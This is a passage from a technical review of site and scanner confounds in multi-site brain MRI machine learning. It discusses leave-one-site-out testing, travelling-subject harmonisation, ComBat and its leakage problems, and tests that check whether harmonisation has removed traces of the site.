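In the first experiment, Benkarim and colleagues trained a classifier on adjacent strata, on strata spread along the scale, or on people drawn at random, and tested it on everyone else. In ABIDE, adjacent strata gave the best cross-validation score within the training set but the worst score on the remaining strata. Adding more adjacent strata made performance on the remaining strata even worse. A developer who chose a training set by its cross-validation score would have picked the one that generalised least. In HBN, by contrast, spread-out strata did better in cross-validation and worse on new people. The weights learned from adjacent strata hardly correlated with those learned from spread-out strata, although the task was the same.

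The second experiment used all 252 ways of choosing five strata out of ten for training. For each choice, the team computed the AUROC on each of the five remaining strata separately. They compared it with

distance = average of |πᵢ − πⱼ|

over every training person i and every person j in the test stratum. In ABIDE, AUROC fell as distance grew, with a correlation of −0.671. In HBN it rose, with a correlation of +0.414. (The article's text calls the HBN relation negative in one place, but the coefficients are positive.)

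Sex explains much of why the classifier did better on people who were less like its training set. In the matched HBN group, 36 percent were women and girls, all of them at the lower end of the scale, whereas the ABIDE group had only five women and girls. When Benkarim and colleagues analysed the sexes separately in HBN, AUROC fell as distance increased for both.

Distance is also confounded with difficulty. A stratum at either end of the scale is, on average, further from the training set than one in the middle. If autism is harder to detect in people at the ends, AUROC will fall with distance even if nothing is lost by training on other people. Benkarim and colleagues built two artificial datasets with a single feature. The one in which the difference between the groups shrank towards the ends of the scale reproduced the ABIDE trend, and the one in which it grew reproduced the HBN trend.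 So the correlations combine the effect of testing on people unlike those in the training set with the difficulty of classifying those people, and their sign may depend mostly on that difficulty. The correlations also look more certain than they are, since the same few hundred people supply all 1,260 test results in each cohort.

Correcting the scans changed the correlations little. In ABIDE the correlation was −0.539 after the team removed the effects of age, sex and site by linear regression, and −0.599 after ComBat. In HBN it was +0.327 after regression and +0.392 after ComBat. Benkarim and colleagues take this as evidence that common corrections are not enough. But they acknowledge that this is a weak test, because matching had already balanced the groups on age, sex and site, leaving the corrections little to remove.

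### When leaving out a site costs nothing

Some studies find little or no gap between conventional cross-validation and leave-one-site-out testing. Rao, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion*, trained a deep network to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from four brain maps per person. Their data came from ADHD-200, a public collection with seven sites, and included 280 people with ADHD and 488 controls. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave a mean accuracy of 74.80 percent. Leave-one-site-out gave 74.94 percent averaged over the seven sites, and 76.54 percent over the five sites that had both groups. *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* reports 67.8 percent with conventional cross-validation and 66.2 percent with leave-one-site-out on a ten-site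 collection.

Rao and colleagues argue that a network relying mainly on site should do worse at a site it has never seen, so their result counts against such reliance, though they don't call it a guarantee. The argument can fail when the left-out site resembles one in the training set. Suppose four hospitals each contribute 100 people. Hospitals A and B have scanners from one manufacturer, and 80 of the people at each are patients. Hospitals C and D have scanners from another manufacturer, and 20 of the people at each are patients. A classifier that ignores illness and answers "patient" whenever it detects the first manufacturer is right 80 percent of the time in a shuffled split. It is also right 80 percent of the time at every left-out hospital, because the training set still includes a hospital with the same make of scanner and the same proportion of patients.

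In ADHD-200, overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a network relies on site. *A New Approach to Investigate the Association between Brain Functional Connectivity* reports 118 children with ADHD and 98 controls at New York University (NYU), one of the two largest sites. Labelling everyone at NYU as ADHD and everyone else as control is right for 508 of the 768 people, or 66 percent, while labelling everyone as control is right for 64 percent. Recognising NYU therefore adds very little to the shuffled score.

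A network could gain more by recognising the two sites that had no ADHD cases. Those sites had 148 people, and a network that identified the sites in a shuffled split could classify everyone there correctly. When Rao and colleagues held those sites out, their network correctly classified about 71 percent of the people there as not having ADHD. Its accuracy on the same 148 people in a shuffled split would be a better test than the overall averages. If that accuracy were close to 100 percent, the network would almost certainly be using site.

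The most persuasive evidence that the network doesn't rely only on scanner differences is its accuracy within a single site. Giving every child at NYU the same answer would be right for at most 55 percent of them, but with NYU held out, the network was right for 79.74 percent. A property shared by all of NYU's children couldn't produce that result, so the network must have picked up something that varies among them. The imaginary manufacturer classifier would fail this test because its AUROC within each hospital is 0.5.

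The network may be detecting differences between the children other than ADHD. In a broad check across the seven sites, Rao and colleagues found that 79.4 percent of the children with combined-type ADHD were male, against 47.2 percent of the controls. On those figures, labeling every boy "ADHD" and every girl "control" would give a balanced accuracy of 66 percent, compared with about 72 percent for the network in shuffled cross-validation. This rule would transfer to any new site with a similar imbalance. The controls were also about a year older on average. Rao and colleagues reported both differences but did not correct for them. Leave-one-site-out testing can expose a shortcut whose link to the label changes from site to site, but a shortcut that works at every site in the collection still raises the measured accuracy.

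How the team chose the final version of each network may also have raised the scores. During training they measured accuracy on the test fold after each of up to 100 passes through the data, and kept the version that scored highest. In one run, accuracy fell from 74.89 to 69.70 percent between two consecutive passes while AUROC stayed at 0.78, so picking the best of 100 passes can add several points by luck. If they chose the leave-one-site-out networks the same way, the smallest sites would have gained most, because accuracy fluctuates more on a small test set. Those gains could hide a modest drop in accuracy on held-out sites.

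The same team found a large gap on the same collection with a different network, which reads the raw functional scans and is described in *Digital pathology of the living brain*. Rao and colleagues quote its accuracy as 98.7 percent in shuffled cross-validation and 78.4 percent in leave-one-site-out cross-validation. Guessing from each site's share of patients could explain only part of this 20-point gap. The network may also have learned how ADHD looks in each site's own scans, or the shuffled split may have put related data in both the training and test sets. A small gap for one classifier therefore does not show that another classifier couldn't exploit site effects in the same collection.

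### Sites that share a scanner

The argument for leave-one-site-out applies to any categorical confound, not only site. Chyzhyk and colleagues write that giving such a confound distinct values in the training and test sets "ensures that the prediction cannot be driven by" it. This is true of a site's identity, because a classifier can't have learned that scans from Utah usually come from patients if its training set contained no scans from Utah.

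But the measurements a classifier receives carry traces of the scanner's manufacturer, model and settings, which can recur at a site with a different name. In the example of the four imaginary hospitals, every left-out hospital uses a type of scanner that also appears in the training data. Chyzhyk and colleagues add that researchers may need to resample the data to remove any association between site and diagnosis, which would fix the problem in this example. If every hospital had equal numbers of patients and controls, the manufacturer classifier's accuracy would drop to 50 percent.

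Real collections contain many such overlaps. Of the 17 ABIDE sites that Esteban and colleagues list, ten have Siemens scanners. Pittsburgh and Utah use the same Siemens model with the same timing settings, and NYU uses that model with different settings. These are three of the four ABIDE sites in the study by Benkarim and colleagues. If a researcher trained a model on Pittsburgh and NYU and tested it on Utah, the test would involve new people but hardly any change of scanner.

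Some ADHD-200 sites also share a scan setting. *Inconsistency in Abnormal Functional Connectivity Across Datasets of ADHD-200 in Children* selected datasets by repetition time, the interval between successive images of the brain. NYU and three datasets from Peking University shared one value, and the Kennedy Krieger Institute and Oregon Health & Science University shared another.

A single site can also use several scanning protocols. *A Computational Model for the Automatic Diagnosis of Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* excluded the Peking scans because they came in three batches with different settings, such as voxel size (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel). If one batch contains a larger share of patients than another, a classifier can use the scanner settings to separate patients from controls, so a good AUROC within Peking would not rule out an acquisition artefact.

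Researchers can make the test stricter by grouping scans by the property they suspect matters. *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets* used leave-one-site-out and two further splits. One trained on scans from 3-tesla scanners and tested on scans from weaker, 1.5-tesla scanners, and the other trained on Siemens scans and tested on scans from other manufacturers. Fomin took a similar precaution by merging the two prompt datasets that had identical system prompts. But researchers have to know or guess which property matters. The scans that Esteban and colleagues' classifier failed on came from a Siemens model that four of the training sites also used, so grouping by manufacturer or model would not have exposed the ghosting problem.

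### People or scanners

Belov and colleagues attribute most of the site effect in the depression data to scanners and their settings. They found that scanner type was the easiest thing to predict from the brain measurements, and that removing the effects of age and sex hardly changed how well a classifier could identify the site. Accuracy on left-out sites was still only 52.6 percent after they balanced age and sex across sites.

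These checks show that traces of the scanner were available to the classifiers, and they make age and sex unlikely as the main cause. They do not rule out other differences between the people. The share of patients in the whole-site folds ranged from 23 to 68 percent, and the cohorts also differed in depression severity, recurrence and medication use. Depression in one cohort may look different from depression in another.

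In ABIDE, both the participants and the scanners differ between sites, so it is hard to tell why a classifier fails at a new site. In Benkarim and colleagues' study, participants were about 15 years old on average at NYU and about 23 in Utah, and the two sites used the same scanner model. If a classifier trained at NYU did badly in Utah, age would be the obvious explanation. If it did badly at Trinity College Dublin, where participants were also about 15 but the scanner was a Philips, the obvious explanation would be the scanner. Either explanation could be wrong, because sites also differ in the instructions they give participants and in whom they include.

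The propensity score cannot separate these causes, because site is one of its three inputs. Two people may be far apart on the scale because they differ in age, sex, site or some combination of these. Benkarim and colleagues name both sampling bias and measurement bias as possible sources of the differences. When they looked at each site separately, the types of error that became more common with distance varied from site to site.

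Splitting the same scans in different ways can show how much accuracy depends on how they are grouped. If each person was scanned at only one site, though, the comparison cannot separate the drop in accuracy caused by differences between scanners from the drop caused by differences between people.

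## Scanning the same people at several sites

When every hospital scans its own volunteers on its own machine, the gap between two hospitals' averages is the sum of two unknowns. Write m for a site's measurement bias and s for its sampling bias. For any one brain measurement at sites A and B,

average at A − average at B = (m_A − m_B) + (s_A − s_B) + chance variation

Adding 0.05 to m_A and subtracting 0.05 from s_A leaves the predicted scans unchanged. More scans of the same kind therefore make the estimate of m_A + s_A more precise but won't separate the two terms.

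A travelling-subject design separates scanner effects from recruitment effects by scanning the same people at both sites. Subtracting each traveller's scan at B from their scan at A cancels their individual traits and leaves the scanner difference, m_A − m_B, plus noise. Suppose healthy volunteers recruited at each site average 0.40 at A and 0.30 at B, and the travellers' scans average 0.07 higher at A. The scanners then account for 0.07 of the 0.10 gap, and recruitment accounts for the other 0.03.

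### Nine travellers and 12 sites

Yamashita and colleagues used this design to study functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together while a person rests in the scanner. They divided the brain into 268 regions, giving 35,778 pairs, or connections. In pooled data from 805 people scanned at nine sites, more than 30 percent of the connections differed significantly between sites. Separately, nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 travelled to 12 sites, including those nine, and completed 411 sessions in total.

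For each connection, the team fitted one linear model to both sets of scans at once:

connectivity = x_m·m + x_hc·s_hc + x_mdd·s_mdd + x_scz·s_scz + x_d·d + x_p·p + const + e

Each x is a row of zeros with at most a single 1, which picks out the value that applies to the scan in question. The other terms are:

- m, the measurement bias, with one value for each of the 12 sites
- s_hc, s_mdd and s_scz, the sampling biases for healthy volunteers (six sites), patients with depression (three sites) and patients with schizophrenia (three sites)
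- d, the average deviation of each disorder from healthy volunteers
- p, each traveller's personal deviation from the average
- const, the overall average, and e, the noise, which includes ordinary differences between participants who did not travel

For a patient with depression in Tokyo, the model adds the constant, Tokyo's m, Tokyo's s_mdd and the depression value of d. For a traveller in Tokyo, it adds the constant, Tokyo's m and that man's p. Because both sums include Tokyo's m, the travellers' scans can inform the analysis of the patients' scans.

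In the fit, the 12 values of m must also sum to zero, and so must the nine values of p and the values in each set of sampling biases. For healthy volunteers, d is set to zero. Without these constraints, one could raise every m by 0.01, lower the constant by 0.01 and fit the data equally well. The constraints make each bias a deviation from the average of the sites in the study, so the model can't detect a distortion common to all 12 scanners, or a kind of patient that every site failed to recruit.

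Yamashita and colleagues estimated the biases only from people scanned under the project's common protocol, which six of the nine sites used. Those six sites had recruited 513 of the 805 people. All the patients with autism came from one site, so the autism value of d also reflects anything unusual about that site's patients.

### Scanner effects as large as the illness

Each factor has 35,778 values, one per connection. The values average about zero, so their standard deviation measures how much the factor typically changes a connection's strength.

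| Factor | Standard deviation across connections |
|---|---|
| Participant (differences between travellers) | 0.0662 |
| Measurement bias | 0.0411 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.0377 |
| Depression | 0.0328 |
| Autism | 0.0297 |
| Sampling bias, healthy volunteers | 0.0267 |
| Sampling bias, schizophrenia | 0.0217 |
| Sampling bias, depression | 0.0214 |

Moving to another scanner typically changed the measurement of a brain connection more than having depression did, and differences in recruitment had effects nearly as large as those of the disorders. Sites had the most similar measurement biases when their scanners shared a phase-encoding direction, a setting that determines the direction in which images are distorted. Sharing a manufacturer mattered second most. Phase-encoding direction varied even though the project had tried to use the same settings everywhere, and a test that held out one manufacturer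 at a time could have missed its effect.

A larger study, *Computational mechanisms of neuroimaging biomarkers* (Yamashita, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025), analysed 84 travellers from two projects with 29 sites between them. Among the newer project's travellers, the median variation across connections was 0.107 between people, 0.026 between scanners and 0.016 between imaging protocols. The median difference between patients and healthy volunteers was 0.019 for depression, 0.020 for autism and 0.029 for schizophrenia. On these figures, scanner effects are about as large as disorder effects rather than clearly larger. For the original nine men, variation between scanners was 0.037 in the same analysis, which is larger than the effect of any of the three disorders.

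Variation between repeated scans of the same person was larger than any of these, at 0.138. Butry, Thomä and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a traveling cohort*, after scanning ten healthy people on a Siemens and a Philips machine within a week. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation that reflects stable differences between people, averaged only 0.22 for functional connections. Researchers therefore need to scan each traveller many times before the average is informative about a scanner.

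### When a scanner effect resembles a disorder

A large scanner effect doesn't necessarily harm a classifier. If a site's measurement bias is m, a linear classifier with weights w adds w·m to the score of everyone scanned there, and this shift is close to zero if m and w are unrelated across connections. Yamashita and colleagues (2019) therefore correlated the 12 measurement-bias patterns with the three disorder patterns. The correlations averaged 0.13 in absolute size, and the largest, between depression and the scanner at Showa University, was 0.31.

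To see what 0.31 means, take a classifier whose weights are simply the depression pattern d. This is the difference-of-averages recipe that some probes use. The average patient scores higher than the average healthy volunteer by d·d, and the scanner moves everybody by d·m, so

shift / gap = correlation × (size of m / size of d) = 0.31 × 0.0411 / 0.0328 = 0.39

A scanner with a measurement bias of average size would therefore shift every score by 39 percent of the gap between the patients' average and the healthy volunteers' average. A threshold midway between the two averages is 50 percent of the gap from each, so an upward shift would bring a typical healthy volunteer close to a diagnosis of depression. For the average correlation of 0.13, the shift is 16 percent.

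Training can find better weights than these. Yamashita and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that use few connections and average the outputs of many fitted versions. Compared with single connections, these classifiers raised the disorder signal almost 15-fold relative to variation between people and between repeated scans. The sizes in the table therefore don't directly measure how much worse a trained classifier will perform at a new site.

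### One population or several

With sampling bias isolated, Yamashita and colleagues (2019) could ask where it comes from. Perhaps all sites draw from one population and differ only by the luck of who volunteered. Let V_k be the variance of the sampling bias across connections at site k, which has N_k healthy volunteers. Luck averages out as a site recruits more people, so

V_k = ξ² / N_k

where ξ² is the variance between individuals. Alternatively, each site may draw from its own subpopulation, with its own average. This adds a term that recruitment at the site can't reduce:

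V_k = ξ² / N_k + σ²

If K sites recruit N people each, the average over all of them has variance σ²/K + ξ²/(KN). Recruiting more people at the same sites shrinks only the second term, so researchers need more sites to reduce the first.

The second formula fitted better. Its AICc, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better, was −108.80, against −96.71 for the single-population formula. The team also fitted each formula to five sites and predicted V_k at the sixth. The second formula had smaller errors, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.047. With six sites, that p-value means it predicted better at five and slightly worse at one. If it had also been slightly worse at a second site, the result would not have been significant. The published formula for AICc also takes the logarithm of each of the six squared errors before adding them, so a near-perfect fit at a single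 site can improve the AICc a great deal.

A more serious problem is that errors in m can be mistaken for σ². If the model overestimates a scanner's measurement bias, it underestimates the sampling bias at that site, and recruiting more volunteers there does little to correct the error. Such errors could be about as large as the sampling bias itself. For the nine travellers, the 2025 analysis found a variation of 0.133 between repeated scans. Averaging 27 sessions, the usual number per site, reduces this to 0.026, while the whole estimated sampling bias for healthy volunteers is 0.0267. In their first fits, Yamashita and colleagues found that estimates of the two biases were negatively correlated, even in data with no real link to site. They added a penalty on large values and tuned it to minimize these correlations. This should reduce the problem, but the test doesn't show how much of σ²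 still comes from these errors.

The recruitment records are better evidence that the sites drew on different groups. At one scanner in Kyoto, the healthy volunteers were 60 men and 17 women with an average age of 22.6, while a centre in Hiroshima had five men and five women with an average age of 43.5. It is less certain how much this difference changes connectivity, and the study had too few sites to run the test for patients.

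### Removing only the scanner's part

Harmonisation then subtracts the model's estimate of a site's m from every scan made there and leaves s unchanged. ComBat and the other usual methods estimate one combined effect per site from the pooled data, so they can also remove part of s.

Yamashita and colleagues compared the methods by splitting the participants, and the travellers' sessions, into two halves. They estimated each correction on one half, applied it to the other, and measured how much measurement bias remained. Subtracting m reduced the bias by 29 percent, while ComBat, the best of the other methods, reduced it by 3 percent. Subtracting m also improved the ratio of the participant and disorder effects to measurement bias by about 40 percent, compared with 3 percent for ComBat.

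This test favours the travelling-subject method, because it compared each method against the bias seen in other sessions of the same nine men, and the competing methods did not use the travellers' scans. The ranking changed when the team trained classifiers on the corrected data and tested them on independent data. ComBat worked best for depression and for predicting age, but did worse than no correction for schizophrenia. The travelling-subject method improved on no correction in all three tasks.

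Travelling-subject correction and ComBat can work equally well for brain structure. In *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*, 14 people visited four scanners, and measurements of 40 of 82 brain regions differed between machines. The intraclass correlation, which measures how well scans of the same person agree, rose from 0.597 to 0.681 with the travelling-subject correction and to 0.683 with ComBat. This correlation doesn't show whether ComBat also removed real differences between groups recruited at different sites.

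### A depression classifier at new hospitals

Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues (2020) put the method to its most demanding test in *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites*. They trained a depression classifier on 713 people from four sites and tested it on 521 people from five others. They subtracted m from the training scans and fitted logistic regressions with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. The final score was the average over 100 such classifiers.

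Accuracy was 66 percent and AUROC was 0.74 both in ten-fold cross-validation on the training sites and at the new sites. Sensitivity stayed at 72 percent, and specificity fell only from 65 to 61 percent. One training site contributed 101 healthy volunteers and no patients, so the classifier could have gained from recognising sites, but a classifier that relied on this should have done worse at the new sites. By contrast, accuracy on the structural scans of depressed patients fell almost to chance when researchers held out whole sites.

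The travellers' scans may have contributed little to the improvement. When Yamashita and colleagues (2020) skipped harmonising the training data, performance did not change significantly. They suggest that the common protocol had left little difference between scanners to remove. Harmonising the test data did improve the results significantly. They had no traveller scans for the test sites, so they harmonised those data with ComBat, giving it each person's diagnosis and depression score to preserve the effects of illness.

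That step uses the diagnoses the classifier is supposed to predict. A hospital couldn't repeat it for undiagnosed patients, so the test may overstate the classifier's accuracy in a clinic. *Comprehensive evaluation of pipelines for classification of psychiatric disorders*, by Takahara, Kashiwagi and colleagues, compared 360 ways of building a classifier from mostly the same scans, and withheld the diagnoses from ComBat to avoid leaking information.

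The travellers also provided a test of the finished classifier, because their condition was the same at every site. Each man had about 50 scans, and on average the classifier correctly labelled him healthy in 84.5 percent of them. The variance of its output was 0.0055 between repeated scans at one site and 0.0037 between the averages of different sites. Changing the scanner therefore affected the output no more than repeating the scan at the same site did.

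The connections behind the score are much less stable. In *Extraction of robust functional connectivity patterns across psychiatric disorders*, Yamashita, Itahashi and colleagues (2026) report that the classifier relied mainly on 25 connections. When they applied the same selection method to the validation data, it picked 65, none of which were among the original 25. A classifier can evidently transfer to new hospitals without identifying a reproducible set of abnormal connections.

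Correcting the training scans doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Common Brain Networks Between Major Depressive-Disorder Diagnosis and Symptoms of Depression*, Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues (2021) used the same corrected scans to predict how severe a person's symptoms were. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.58 at the training sites and 0.20 at the independent ones. As the team cautions, much of this drop may be ordinary overfitting, because they set the final weights on the same people who gave the 0.58.

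### Whether a scanner affects everyone alike

The linear model assumes that a scanner adds the same amount to everyone's connectivity. Suppose a noisy scanner shrinks every value by 20 percent instead. If a connection averages 0.50 in healthy people and 0.30 in patients on a good scanner, it averages 0.40 and 0.24 on the noisy one. Scanning healthy travellers on both would give a measurement bias of −0.10. Subtracting that bias restores the healthy average to 0.50 but raises the patients' average only to 0.34, so the gap between the groups is 0.16 instead of 0.20. ComBat does rescale each site's measurements, and Yamashita and colleagues (2019) suggest building something similar into their method.

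The additive model seems to leave something out. In the 2025 analysis, the variation not explained by people, protocols and scanners was 0.160, more than the 0.138 between repeated scans. Unexplained variation like this would arise if a scanner affected some people more than others, or if the travellers changed between visits.

If scanner effects do depend on the person, the choice of travellers affects the results. The study used nine healthy men in their twenties and early thirties to estimate scanner effects for patients of both sexes, and the patients with depression were 43 years old on average. The model also has no term for a general difference between the travellers and the other healthy volunteers. It gives both groups the same constant and makes their deviations average to zero, so any such difference ends up in the noise or distorts the estimates of measurement bias.

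Scanning larger groups of travellers is expensive. According to the review *Machine Learning for Brain MRI Data Harmonisation*, most travelling-subject datasets contain no more than 20 people, and some leave so long between scans that the travellers' brains may have changed. The newer Japanese project reduced the burden with a hub-and-spoke plan. Each of its 75 travellers visited at least three of 17 sites, including one of three hubs. The hubs let researchers compare sites that share no travellers.

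Even so, a study can't estimate m for a hospital that no traveller has visited. In *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by using travellers only to test their correction, not to fit it. They trained a neural network, HACA3+, on scans of 996 people from 132 scanners at 64 sites. The network separates the anatomy in a structural scan from the contrast and artefacts, then redraws the anatomy in the style of a chosen scanner. It doesn't assume that scanner effects are additive.

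One test set for HACA3+ contains scans of a single healthy man from 116 machines. Before correction, the measured volume of his cerebral white matter varied between scanners with a standard deviation of 6.2 percent of the mean. HACA3+ reduced this to 1.5 percent. The earlier version of the network, trained on data from 21 scanners, reduced it to 1.8 percent, and the two versions did not differ significantly across brain regions. Training on six times as many scanners therefore brought no clear benefit on this test.

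Scans of one man can show that a correction reduces differences between machines, but not that it preserves differences between people. A network that gave every brain the same white-matter volume would reduce the variation between his scans to zero. Hays and colleagues also tested three small groups of travellers. In two of them, the versions did not differ significantly. In the third, 20 people were each scanned on six machines, and the new version's images consistently matched each person's first scan more closely, mainly because of the larger training set. One of the first two groups included nine people with multiple sclerosis. This partly answers the objection that healthy volunteers stand in for patients, but only for multiple sclerosis, and most of the training scans also came from people with that disease. Hays and colleagues did not test the network on other patient groups, or measure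 whether its corrected images make a diagnostic classifier more accurate at a new hospital.

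## Testing whether traces of the site have been removed

Most pooled collections contain no travellers, so researchers usually check a correction indirectly, by training a classifier to identify the site each scan came from. If its accuracy falls after harmonisation, they conclude that the correction worked. *Superpixel-ComBat multi-site harmonization of unpaired T1W MRI data in Huntington's disease* (Coleman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this test on scans from six scanners, with healthy volunteers of similar age and the same sex as stand-ins for travellers. The accuracy of networks trained to identify the scanner fell from 74.1 percent on unseen images before the correction to 39.3 percent after it. Coleman and colleagues took this as evidence of effective harmonisation, although guessing would give 16.7 percent.

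A classifier can easily tell which site a brain scan came from, even when the scans look alike to a person. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, gave an early demonstration with 592 people, half from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank. The groups were matched for age and sex, and both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with similar settings. The team removed the skull from each image, evened out the brightness and aligned the brains. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, still identified the correct study for 97 percent of people. When the team replaced the images with maps of grey matter, accuracy was between 80 and 97 percent, depending on the software and the alignment.

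### How ComBat works

Glocker and colleagues tested standard preprocessing, not ComBat, which estimates site effects explicitly. As Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021) set out in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, ComBat models each measurement, such as the thickness of one region of the cortex, as

y = α + x·β + γ + δ·e

Here α is the overall average, x lists a person's recorded traits (typically age, sex and diagnosis), and β holds the effects of those traits. Each site has its own shift γ and scaling factor δ for each measurement, and e is what remains.

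ComBat first estimates α and β by least squares on the pooled data. It then estimates γ and δ for each site, partly pooling the estimates across measurements. If a small site's shift in one region looks extreme beside its shifts in other regions, ComBat pulls that estimate towards the rest. Finally, it computes

harmonised y = (y − α − x·β − γ) / δ + α + x·β

Suppose the model predicts a thickness of 2.50 mm for a woman of a given age, and her scan gives 2.85 mm. Her site has a shift of 0.10 mm and a scaling factor of 1.25. Subtracting the prediction and the shift leaves 0.25 mm, dividing by 1.25 gives 0.20 mm, and adding the prediction back gives 2.70 mm.

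The result depends on which traits the researchers list. ComBat preserves the effects of those traits, but it can absorb any other difference between the people at two sites into γ and remove it. It also uses the same β everywhere, so it assumes that age, for example, has the same effect at every site. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) reports that this assumption is often wrong and leads to flawed corrections. Listing the diagnosis carries a different risk, which is that ComBat can introduce spurious associations. Chen and colleagues cite cases of this and advise particular care when the proportion of patients differs between sites.

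### What ComBat leaves behind

ComBat corrects one measurement at a time, so it doesn't remove differences between sites in how measurements vary together. For example, two measurements might each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at both sites, but a correlation of 0.8 at site A and −0.8 at site B. ComBat would leave them unchanged. Yet classifying a scan as site A when the two measurements have the same sign, and as site B otherwise, would be correct about 80 percent of the time if the measurements are normally distributed.

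Chen and colleagues found such differences in 62 measurements of cortical thickness from 505 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They trained random forests to detect whether a scan came from a Siemens machine. The median AUROC was 0.89 on the uncorrected data and 0.66 after ComBat. Their method, CovBat, adds a second round of shifting and scaling, applied to combinations of measurements that tend to vary together. CovBat lowered the median to 0.46, but in simulations with few people and many measurements, it sometimes made the site easier to detect.

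A test that examines each measurement separately would miss these differences. *Harmonization Benchmarking Tool for Neuroimaging Datasets* (2022) tested diffusion scans voxel by voxel and found site effects in 43 percent of voxels before correction and in none after ComBat. The paper cautions that finding none may reflect a limitation of the detection method as much as the success of ComBat.

ComBat can also look more effective than it is if researchers fit it to everyone before splitting the data. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024) measured this leakage in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, using scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites. For cortical thickness in children at 11 of those sites, a site classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.45 on uncorrected data. When the team fitted ComBat to all the children, accuracy fell to 0.09, which is chance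 level. When they fitted it to the training folds alone, accuracy was 0.13, slightly but significantly above chance. They ran this stricter test on two types of measurement in four age groups, and the classifier could still detect site in seven of the eight analyses.

Leakage can push accuracy below chance. Fitting ComBat to the training and test people together makes each site's average roughly equal to the common average. If the training people at a site happen to lie above that average, the test people from the same site must lie below it, so the classifier learns a difference that is reversed in the test data. In simulated data with three sites of 25 people each, Marzi and colleagues found an accuracy of 0.253 with leakage and 0.330 on separate test data, where chance is 0.333. Fitting the correction on training data alone avoids this problem but is not a complete solution. Hillman, Chen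 and colleagues (2026) report in *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies* that existing ways of combining harmonisation with machine learning either leak data, leave site effects in the test data or weaken real biological associations.

### Retraining the site classifier

Coleman, Chen, Marzi and their colleagues all trained new site classifiers on the corrected data. Some studies instead train one classifier on the original scans and apply it unchanged to the corrected ones. This test is much weaker. If someone swapped black and white in every image, a fixed classifier would probably fail, even though the swap is reversible and so removes no information.

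Islam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, examined how misleading such a test can be. They took one slice from each of 1,112 scans from the 17 ABIDE sites and applied seven harmonisation methods, most of them meant to make every image look as if it came from NYU. They then tested site classifiers on images from 90 people at the other 16 sites. The table gives balanced accuracy for classifiers trained on the original scans; guessing would give 0.06. Ranges cover five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of training examples.

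| Images tested | One fixed classifier | Same recipe, five seeds | Trained four times as long, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 0.95 | 0.81–0.98 | 1.00 |
| ComBat, pixel by pixel | 0.27 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.28–0.42 |
| CycleGAN | 0.31 | 0.13–0.59 | 0.44–0.54 |
| StarGAN, aggressive setting | 0.21 | 0.18–0.54 | 0.65–0.81 |
| HACA3 | 0.25 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.07 | – | – |

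CycleGAN and StarGAN are networks that translate images from one style to another. On identical CycleGAN outputs, changing only the site classifier's random seed moved its accuracy from 0.13 to 0.59, so the same harmonisation could look like a near-complete success or a clear failure. One classifier scored 0.98 on the original scans but 0.20 on the CycleGAN images, so checking the classifiers on original scans would not have revealed the problem.

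The blur had the lowest accuracy, though it harmonised nothing and moved the images' brightness further from NYU's. The fixed classifier assigned almost every blurred image to Yale. Checking which site the classifier assigns images to would therefore expose the blur, but not the traces of site that HACA3 leaves behind. HACA3 is the earlier version of the HACA3+ network that Hays and colleagues tested on travellers. The fixed classifier assigned 40 percent of HACA3's outputs to NYU, as a successful correction should make it do, and longer training barely changed the accuracy. But when Islam and colleagues trained a new classifier on HACA3's outputs, it scored 0.75. A classifier given only a histogram of each image's brightness values, with no anatomy, scored 0.71.

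HACA3 can still be useful despite the score of 0.75. *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements* found that it gave more consistent brain volumes across scanning protocols than ComBat or another neural network did. A correction can make a particular measurement more comparable while leaving plenty of other information that identifies the site.

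The audit covers one collection, one target site and between 2 and 15 test participants per site, and the team wrote most of the harmonisation software themselves without tuning it. These results are too limited to rank the methods, but they do show that a fixed classifier's low accuracy does not establish that site information is absent.

### Untrained networks and raw images

High accuracy is also open to misreading. Researchers now pretrain large networks on brain scans and then, much as with language models, train a linear probe on the activations to find out what the network has learned. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, did this for 546 people from six ABIDE sites. The three networks had the same architecture. One was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, one was pretrained on CT scans, and one had random weights and no training at all. Rahbar rescaled balanced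 accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect:

score = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of categories, here six sites.

The networks only preserved site information that was already in the scans. At the deepest layer, the untrained network scored 0.956 for site, higher than the networks pretrained on brain scans (0.948) and CT scans (0.926), so pretraining does not explain the high scores. Rahbar also tested the scans without a network, shrinking each to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, too coarse to show much anatomy. A linear classifier on those 1,728 numbers scored 0.95.

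An untrained network cannot replace the test on raw input, because random layers destroy some kinds of information. Rahbar also examined functional connectivity in people from the same collection. A linear model on the raw connections explained 51 percent of the variation in age, but after five random layers it explained none, while the site score was still 0.36. If a pretrained network had then predicted age well, it would have seemed, compared with the untrained network alone, to have discovered information that a linear model could already extract from the raw input. For a language-model probe, the equivalent of the raw-input test is a classifier that uses only the text of the prompt.

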